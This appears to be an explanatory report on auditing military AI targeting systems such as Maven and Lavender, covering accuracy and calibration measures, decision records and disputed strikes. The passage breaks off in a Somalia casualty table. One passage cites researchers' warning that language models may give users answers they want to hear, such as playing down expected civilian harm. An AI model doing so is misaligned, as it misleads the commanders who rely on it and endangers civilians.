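# Auditing Military AI Targeting Systems for Flaws and Bias, and the Limits of Explainability

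## How AI enters a targeting decision, and what can be audited

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images, intercepted messages and other intelligence for things they might attack. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

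In an audit, people who did not build or run a system examine it systematically against stated criteria and report what they find. Targeting software is hard to audit because armies keep it secret and change it often. Can outsiders, such as a national audit office or a parliamentary committee, examine it well enough to find its flaws? Can other AI systems help them? When someone must be held accountable for a strike, what does an explanation of the AI's output add? The answers depend largely on where in the targeting process the software acts and what records it leaves.

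### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone video with machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-integration company, took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider Maven program, which includes models that recognize objects in images, from the Smart System, the platform on which users see and act on the results. An auditor needs that distinction because a wrong label on the screen may come from a model built by another company. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counted at least 21 companies that had helped develop the platform with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

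Maven takes in intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and maps. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the Pentagon's figure of about 6 million pages a day for text alone. Maven produces a marked-up map, lists and suggestions. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) describes yellow boxes around possible targets, blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender that proposes which weapon to send against which target.

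Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command, including the reserves.

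Allies are also buying Maven. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported a Polish contract in November. The deal is worth about $300 million over five years according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), and the Polish defense minister promised that access keys, servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. That would give a Polish auditor only part of what an audit requires, because the suppliers presumably hold the evidence of how the builders trained and tested the models.

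Officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. AI may have first detected a target, or analysts may have entered it from an existing list and used Maven only to assign a weapon. The totals don't separate these cases or show how often the detections were correct.

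### One possible target, from satellite image to damage report

Military manuals divide the targeting cycle differently, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying and checking a target, executing the mission, and assessing the strike afterwards. In practice, the phases overlap, and a later phase can lead back to an earlier one. An imaginary vehicle parked beside a farm, apparently a mobile missile launcher, will serve as an example.

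A commander first sets the goal, such as destroying the launchers that threaten a port. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that AI support for setting such high-level goals was probably still more aspiration than reality. But some choices that affect the vehicle by the farm were made long before the commander set the goal, when developers decided which kinds of object the software should look for and somebody labeled the pictures it learned from.

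Computer-vision software scans each satellite image for possible targets. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes algorithms that detect launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships in optical or radar images and publish the results to the whole staff on a live map layer. Each mark on the map is a statistical guess, which an analyst confirms or rejects after looking at the image. This is the first human check, and it covers only what the software marked. If the software misses a launcher or doesn't label a family in a farmyard, the analyst has no mark to review. Human review was also incomplete under the older practice. CSIS notes that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage.

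Next, the platform combines the detection with other data, such as a radar emission, an intercepted call and a report of a similar vehicle from the previous month. This step is called data fusion. Analysts used to do it by hand across separate systems, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that gathering the data took 97 percent of their time. Fusion also creates a risk, because three entries can look like three separate confirmations when they all come from one old report. To detect this, an auditor must be able to trace each entry to its source.

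The vehicle now goes on a list of targets. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven combined with a language model could generate lists by type of target and rank them by strategic importance. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system in which each entry also includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). People vet the list, remove what they may not lawfully attack and settle the priorities, but they start from the order the software proposed.

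When a user selects a vehicle, Maven compares the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request then goes up the chain of command. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Maven passes the target data and fire orders to an artillery unit only after a human approves. In a scenario sketched by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target is about to move and the only munition at hand has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians. They exercise real judgment, but they base it on a damage estimate supplied by the software.

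After the strike, analysts study new video and record the damage in Maven. Klare reports that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken assessment can directly affect the next list.

People review the label, the list, the strike request and the damage, but it is less clear how much attention they can give them. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 met that goal and one person handled each decision, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence concerns speed and staffing.

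One of the human checks may also be weakening. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". An auditor would have to establish whether anyone had looked at a report before commanders used it in deciding to strike.

### Different kinds of software fail differently

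Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. With a decision-support system, the same mistake does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. An audit of such a system therefore has to cover the people who use it as well as the software, and in particular whether they can and do reject bad outputs.

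The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon can come down to a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defense missile, which an operator fires in manual mode but which engages targets by itself in automatic mode. American policy still depends heavily on the distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves out decision support. They think the omission rests on the false assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" for much the same reason.

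*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics should name the type of system they mean, because an objection to one type may not apply to another. The distinction is also useful to auditors. Some decision-support tools only apply fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always produces the same output, and an auditor can check the result by repeating the calculation.

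An image classifier is software that sorts objects in a picture into categories, such as "launcher" or "truck". An auditor can test it on pictures whose correct labels are known and count the errors. The same test measures calibration, which is how closely the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the labels it assigns with 90 percent confidence are correct.

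A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text that can answer an analyst's question, summarize reports or suggest a course of action. One answer may mix sound statements with an unsupported one, so scoring it requires judging each statement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a model may produce answers its users want to hear, such as ones that play down expected civilian harm. They base this on experiments with advanced models and consider it plausible in military use, but they do not report a case from Maven.

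Maven uses image models and language models in sequence. The language models can search thousands of the image models' detections for patterns over time. An image model's error can therefore reappear, stated confidently, in a language model's output, and testing each model separately would miss this.

A system's parts also change. When CSIS described Maven's language functions, they ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic. Anthropic then got into a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to switch. An audit done before such a switch no longer describes the product in use, even though its name is the same.

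### How an audit differs from other checks

Militaries already check their targeting systems and decisions in several ways, and officials may point to any of them when someone asks for an audit.

| Check | Who does it | When | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | The builders, often with military users | Before release and at updates | Whether the software works as intended |
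| Legal weapons review | Government lawyers with technical advisers | Before fielding | Whether forces can lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare |
| Review of a single target | Analysts, commanders, legal advisers | Before a strike | Whether to attack this person or object |
| Investigation after a strike | Military or outside investigators | After suspected error or harm | What happened in this case, and who is answerable |
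| Audit | People who neither built nor run the system | At intervals | Whether the system and its safeguards meet stated criteria |

Developer testing can work well. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and helped the developers improve it. But the people who run these tests also want the system in service, and they choose the test conditions. The Pentagon has a testing office separate from the developers, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved its staff, according to Brennan Center for Justice research cited by Tom's Hardware.

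The legal weapons review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It is debatable whether Article 36 covers software that only advises, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory for decision-support software. Even then, a single review before fielding would soon be out of date, because this kind of software can change quickly. Developers working with the 18th Airborne Corps, for example, revised Maven in 90-day cycles.

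A commander who reviews one target, or ten in a night, cannot notice that the detector errs more often near farms than elsewhere. Investigators also see a single case, and they start from harm that has already come to light, as when outdated maps led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An auditor can sample from all cases, including targets that analysts rejected and strikes nobody complained about. The auditor can also examine the other checks, such as whether testing covered snowy conditions and whether lawyers reviewed the current version of the system. An audit cannot replace the review of each target because it will not stop a bad strike that is about to happen.

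Who conducts an audit matters as much as how thorough it is. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered all oversight of Maven to move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office had already been paying for the licenses and managing the text functions, so even a thorough audit by its own staff would be an internal review.

### Errors, records and explanations

If the vehicle by the farm is a milk tanker, the software has produced a false positive, meaning it has marked a civilian person or object as a military target. Bias is systematic error that affects some people, places or situations more than others. If the detector learned mostly from desert pictures and confuses tankers with launchers more often in snow, people in cold regions face more of the risk. Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. For example, an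 analyst might confirm the label on the tanker because the yellow box is already there, even though they would have questioned a junior colleague who made the same identification.

Auditors need different evidence for each of these faults. To count false positives, they must know what the objects really were. To find bias, they must break the errors down by place, season or group, because a good overall score can hide poor performance in snow. Automation bias is visible only in how people behave. The share of labels that analysts reject is ambiguous, since a low share may mean that the software is accurate or that the analysts are inattentive.

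People often confuse three further terms. Explainability is the degree to which people can be told, accurately and usefully, why a system gave a particular output, such as which features of the tanker led to the label "launcher". Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, software version, output and people led to a decision. Public transparency is how much citizens may learn about the system and its errors. A system could be traceable without being transparent to the public, for example if a parliamentary committee could read the complete records only in closed session. A ministry could also publish a general description of the system that lacks the detail needed to reconstruct a strike.

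Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for logs together with readable "reasoning traces", the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer, so that outputs are both explainable and auditable. A stored trace shows what the model wrote, which may not reflect what actually produced the answer. They ask separately for traces that do reflect this, a property known as faithfulness. An auditor can also learn something from the logs alone. If the log for the tanker contains the image, the software version, a confidence of 91 percent and an analyst's confirmation four seconds later, the auditor has grounds to question the review without knowing why the model chose "launcher".

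## Accuracy checks on Lavender and Maven

An army can estimate how often its targeting software is right by having analysts check a sample of its outputs. Israeli intelligence reportedly did this about two weeks into the war that began on October 7, 2023, with Lavender, software that helps it identify members of armed groups in Gaza. Lavender was reportedly right in 90 percent of the cases checked, and the army is said to have relied on it far more heavily afterwards. The army denies that it uses software in this way.

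### What the officers said and what the army says

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. Its claims come from six unnamed intelligence officers who served during the war and had worked with AI targeting. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with the same characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and a high score made a person a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

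The officers said Lavender had been an auxiliary tool before intelligence staff checked its accuracy. The staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use and no longer required officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, confirming that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant a mistake. If the target was a man, the officer had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of the harm to civilians.

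This check could not catch what the same officer called the most common error, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they said they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is a terrorist. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. In a longer account, the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, call the press claims "completely false". They say that a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the finding, and a commander must then weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. They also say that nobody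 may treat a person's presence in the database as sufficient grounds for an attack.

The army and the officers may disagree partly because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. But they also disagree about what the software is. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI center at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The speaker described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. The speaker doesn't name Lavender in the quoted passages, but the description suggests that the army had a tool for scoring people.

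### What "90 percent accurate" could have measured

Imagine a town of 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are militants, and two programs that each find 1,800 of them.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Militants marked | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Civilians marked (false positives) | 200 | 9,800 |
| Militants missed | 200 | 200 |
| Civilians left unmarked | 97,800 | 88,200 |
| **Accuracy** | 99.6% | 90% |
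| **Precision** | 90% | 16% |
| **False-positive rate** | 0.2% | 10% |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the program sorts correctly. Precision is the share of marked people who are militants. The false-positive rate is the share of civilians whom the program marks. Because 98 percent of the town is civilian, a program that marked nobody would be 98 percent accurate. Program B is 90 percent accurate, even though 84 percent of the people on its list are civilians, because it does not mark most civilians.

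In Abraham's account, the staff drew their sample from people Lavender had selected, which would make the 90 percent a measure of precision. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers, says that Unit 8200 sampled and cross-checked Lavender's "predictions", which could include people it had not marked. Precision seems the likelier reading. If the figure is precision and held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. That would be about one in 600 of Gaza's civilians, so an official could truthfully quote a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent for the same list.

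All of these measures depend on somebody knowing the true answers. Here, the people who decided them worked for Unit 8200, which had also developed Lavender. Neither article explains what they compared the results with. If they used the same phone records that had produced the scores, they would have repeated some of the program's errors, since a record that assigns a phone to the wrong man misleads the checker too. For example, if they confirmed 360 of 400 identifications but were wrong about one in 20 of those, they would have measured a precision of 90 percent when the true figure was 85.5 percent, and they couldn't have detected the difference from the sample.

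The definition of a correct answer matters as much. The reported check measured "affiliation with Hamas", which could include police and civil defense workers, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed them. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants. Checkers using the same loose definition would have counted these employees as correct results.

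Prewar estimates allow a rough check of the 90 percent figure. The Guardian cites American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, that would be 33,300, more than the wing's entire estimated membership. Islamic Jihad's fighters, wartime recruits, low prewar estimates or a broad definition of "operative" could account for the difference.

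The list also changed. An officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative sometimes brought in civil defense workers and police. Lowering the threshold usually adds people who are less likely to be militants than those already on the list. For example, if the first 10,000 names are 90 percent correct and the next 10,000 are 60 percent correct, the whole list is 75 percent correct, but a check done at the old threshold would still show 90 percent.

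### What a sample of several hundred can establish

Even a well-designed check is uncertain because another random sample could contain a different number of errors. Suppose the staff examined 400 people and found 40 errors, or 10 percent. The standard error, which measures how much results typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 13 percent. If the staff repeated the check many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true error rate. On a list of 37,000 people, an error rate in this range would mean that about 2,600 to 4,800 were wrongly marked.

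That is precise enough for a decision about the list as a whole, but much less useful for any group within it. Suppose 20 of the 400 people had recently acquired a used phone, and the staff found two errors among them. The error rate is again 10 percent, but the simple formula now gives an interval from minus 3 to 23 percent, and an error rate cannot be negative. An exact calculation shows that two errors in 20 cases are reasonably compatible with any true error rate from about 1 to 32 percent. The army could not tell from this sample whether Lavender was almost faultless for such people or wrong about nearly a third of them.

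These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are valid only if the sample was random, the checkers were right, and the software and threshold stayed the same. A larger sample would narrow them but would not fix any of the problems of definition.

### Maven's figures and their age

The public figures for Maven include a comparison with people, which the Lavender figure lacks. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, as cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. A Nordot summary of the Bloomberg report says the figures are specifically for identifying a tank, and gives the low figure, 30 percent, for snow.

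Maven's 60 percent and Lavender's 90 percent don't show that Lavender was the better system, because the two figures probably measure different quantities and Lavender rated people, who are far harder to verify than tanks. Maven's figure could mean that it recognized 60 of every 100 tanks and missed 40, which would leave unknown how many tractors it labeled as tanks. It could instead mean that 60 of every 100 tank labels were correct and the other 40 were false positives. A commander worried about missing an attack needs to know the first rate, while someone who drives a tractor near the front has more reason to care about the second.

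Reported accuracy figures for Maven's early algorithms varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm the team sent to the Middle East, for video from a small reconnaissance drone, identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy after a week of combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes special operators in Somalia who disconnected the software because they found it useless. They later got some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but the software's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

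These reports may concern different deployments, but they don't necessarily contradict each other. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 other things as vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

The 2024 figures are also out of date. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how quickly Maven's performance could change. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms had not been adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The results improved after American staff gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. An auditor can therefore infer little about the Maven that American forces used over Iran in 2026 from a percentage without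 a date, a software version and a description of the terrain.

More recently, officials have said less about error rates than about speed, though an image model can become much faster without making fewer mistakes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, and its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for it. The NGA's director told a 2025 conference that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). In The Cipher Brief, a speaker from the program said the best measure of a year's progress was how fast the models process images, and reported an 80 percent improvement in delay.

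The agency has also begun to accredit image models against formal evaluation criteria. According to MeriTalk, it had accredited two by 2025, one of them from Maven, and had introduced a standard model card, which describes a model and its intended use. An auditor should ask for that card and the test results behind it before relying on any press figure.

Auditors should also ask how the program determines whether a deployed model's detections were correct. An officer quoted by Kraus described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If developers count every accepted label as correct, measured accuracy will rise as users become less careful.

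### When the stated confidence is wrong

Poor accuracy is easier to manage when the software gives low confidence to the labels it gets wrong, because people can check those first. This works only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was badly calibrated. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the developers had fed the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and it did well under ideal conditions. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 percent.

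A user who believed that confidence figure would expect 10 wrong labels in 100 but get 75. The usual safeguard, having an analyst review low-confidence labels, would fail too. If the Air Force had required review of every label below 80 percent confidence, and most of the program's labels carried a confidence near 90 percent, hardly any would have reached the analyst. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the result was a reason to give up on AI for detecting targets. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such systems brittle, meaning they cannot cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. More varied training images would help, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get.

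To measure calibration, an auditor can group labels by confidence score, such as 85 to 95 percent, and count how many in each group are correct. The auditor has to repeat this for each sensor and viewing angle. A check using only oblique images might have shown the Air Force program to be accurate and well calibrated, and its developers could have reported that result in good faith.

The same question applies to the scores that the officers attributed to Lavender. If the scores were calibrated as probabilities, about 30 percent of the people with a score of 70 would not be militants, and an officer who lowered the threshold to 70 could estimate how many more civilians the list would include. Without calibration, the scores would show only that one man resembled known militants more closely than another did, not how likely either man was to be a militant.

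### What an outsider can take from an internal check

If the officers' account is true, the Lavender check is strong evidence that the army knew the system would mark some people wrongly, and a commander could hardly call such errors unforeseeable. Army staff found that about one in ten of the people they sampled did not belong on the list, and the army approved wider use anyway. One officer said they treated mistakes "statistically". Another defended accepting the margin of error for junior militants because there was no time to investigate each one.

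The check is much weaker evidence that the software was good enough. An outsider cannot repeat it without the sampled cases, the definition of a militant, the threshold and the software version. The result also doesn't show how the software affected a given strike, which Nadibaidze and colleagues consider difficult to establish without privileged access. Manson similarly argues that the public needs concrete examples of where Maven's algorithms are reliable and where they aren't to judge whether the Pentagon is moving too fast. She argues that an assurance that a human always decides is not enough.

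The Israeli dispute also shows that an audit may need to measure the precision of the targets analysts approve, rather than Lavender's own precision. The IDF says that its tools can never be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". If analysts investigate every name, the approved list could be much more precise than Lavender's. If officers only confirmed that each person was a man, their review would have removed few errors, and the approved list would have been about as unreliable as Lavender's. Records of how long each review took, what the analyst opened and how many names were rejected would help an auditor decide which account is closer to the truth. The Jerusalem Post also quotes an army statement that such tools have "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Checking that claim would require error rates from before and after the tools were introduced.

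## The February 2024 strikes in Iraq: when nobody can say whether AI was used

On the night of February 2 to 3, 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in about half an hour. The strikes were retaliation for an attack that had killed three US service members at a base in Jordan. Later that month, an American official said AI had helped find the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military has accepted that he was a civilian. When journalists asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to his death, the military couldn't tell them.

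### The official's claim and the student's death

The official was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, which reported her interview, said that machine learning algorithms from Project Maven "helped to narrow down targets" for the more than 85 strikes. That phrase is the reporter's, and Moore herself was quoted as saying only that "we've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". Maven may have marked every target that night, or only some. Moore added that US forces used Maven to find possible targets but not to verify them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI.

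Al-Rawi lived in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that he heard noise overhead, stepped out of his home and died when a missile destroyed a parked car beside him. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighborhood. US forces blamed some of the damage on a secondary explosion. The conflict monitor Airwars found that most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, though one listed him among a militia brigade's dead.

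The military acknowledged the death in stages. CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force against Islamic State, concluded in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, but it treated al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen as one case. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists one man killed at al-Qaim. The entry doesn't explain the lower number or mention AI. The unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the site. It relied on aerial sensors, intelligence reports, imagery, public sources and the Iraqi foreign ministry.

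It also doesn't explain what went wrong. Analysts may have mistaken a civilian object for a military one. The target may have been genuine but the estimate of civilian harm wrong, or stored weapons may have exploded. Al-Rawi could have died even if Maven had correctly identified a weapons store.

### What Central Command was asked, and what it answered

Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Central Command spokesperson first replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had taken place and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said nobody had found errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

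But the spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. Airwars made a broader claim in its summary, that the military cannot tell whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The spokesperson was referring to a single strike, and could have meant only that they didn't know which strikes Moore had in mind. An unnamed American official had said at the time that the force added a few "dynamic targets" as the mission began, so even the planners' original list may not have covered every strike.

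The two answers are compatible if "no indication" means that the investigation file didn't mention AI. That would not be surprising, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. If investigators don't ask about AI, its absence from the file is weak evidence that nobody used it.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implied the military was keeping no record of its targeting assessments. That may go too far, because a spokesperson for the task force might not have seen logs held elsewhere. They could be at the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina, to which Airwars attributes the targeting, or at the agency that runs Maven's image models. But logs would be of almost no use to an auditor if nobody could match them to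 specific strikes.

A Pentagon instruction issued in December 2023, six weeks before the strikes, directs commands to document the causes of civilian harm and to archive accurate data about operations "to the greatest extent practicable". As the Department of Defense summarizes it, the instruction does not specifically require commands to record whether software found the target.

### Barisha: the detection that came to light seven years later

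In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

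The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book. Until then, outsiders examining the case had no reason to ask what the software had detected and with what confidence, or what the commander had seen on the screen.

The case also makes it harder to say what counts as an AI error. If Maven's task was to find vehicles, an accuracy check would count the detection as correct. Somebody still had to decide that the vehicle was a threat, and the public account doesn't show who did so or on what evidence. A useful record would therefore keep the software's label separate from the military judgment that people added to it.

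### What a decision record needs

Traceability depends on a record of each target, from the first data to the damage report. The table shows what such a record might contain for the milk tanker that a detector mistook for a missile launcher. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the tanker | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Target number | The same number on the detection, strike order and damage report | Which strike followed from which detection |
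| Source data and their dates | Satellite image from that morning; vehicle report from a month earlier | Old data, or one report counted twice |
| Model version and settings | Detector 4.2; marks objects above 80 percent confidence | A faulty update or a lowered threshold |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 91 percent | A wrong label or misplaced confidence |
| What the reviewer saw | Yellow box and label; snow warning on another screen | A display that hid something important |
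| Time and actions | Confirmed after four seconds; full image not opened | A hurried review |
| Changes | Analyst raised the priority from "medium" to "high" | An error that a person introduced |
| Approval | Names, times, legal advice and estimate of civilian harm | Who decided, and on what basis |
| Later findings | Milk tanker | A false positive |

Without these entries, four different faults can look the same after the strike. The month-old report may have been out of date, as was the information behind the strike on a school in Minab. The model may have mislabeled a clear image. The display may have hidden the snow warning, or the analyst may have seen it and ignored it. Only the last is mainly a failure by the analyst, and each needs a different remedy. For example, retraining the detector would not fix a display that hid the warning.

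The record also needs an entry for "no AI used". If the field is blank, an investigator can't tell whether people found the target without AI or someone failed to record its use. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. That label would help if it stayed with the information when an analyst copied it into a target file.

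Software could fill in most of the fields, but auditors would need more than a log to answer some later questions. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Armed forces should therefore keep the original input and a working copy of each model version, so that an auditor can run the case again. They should also save the original output, because a language model may produce a different one when rerun.

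Congress has considered requiring such records. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions that are good enough for review after an attack. It covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it could reach decision-support software, but it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Office of Senator Schiff (2026) describes a similar requirement in a separate bill. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added a record-keeping duty to its draft of the annual defense bill, though Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, called its path through the full Congress uncertain. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

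Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been losing the people and records it would need. Its civilian protection center shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The department's inspector general also found that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended, Military Times reported.

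### Somalia before and after Maven

Missing records also make it hard to tell whether AI targeting leads to more civilian deaths or fewer. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars tried to find out for Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes their figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

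| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

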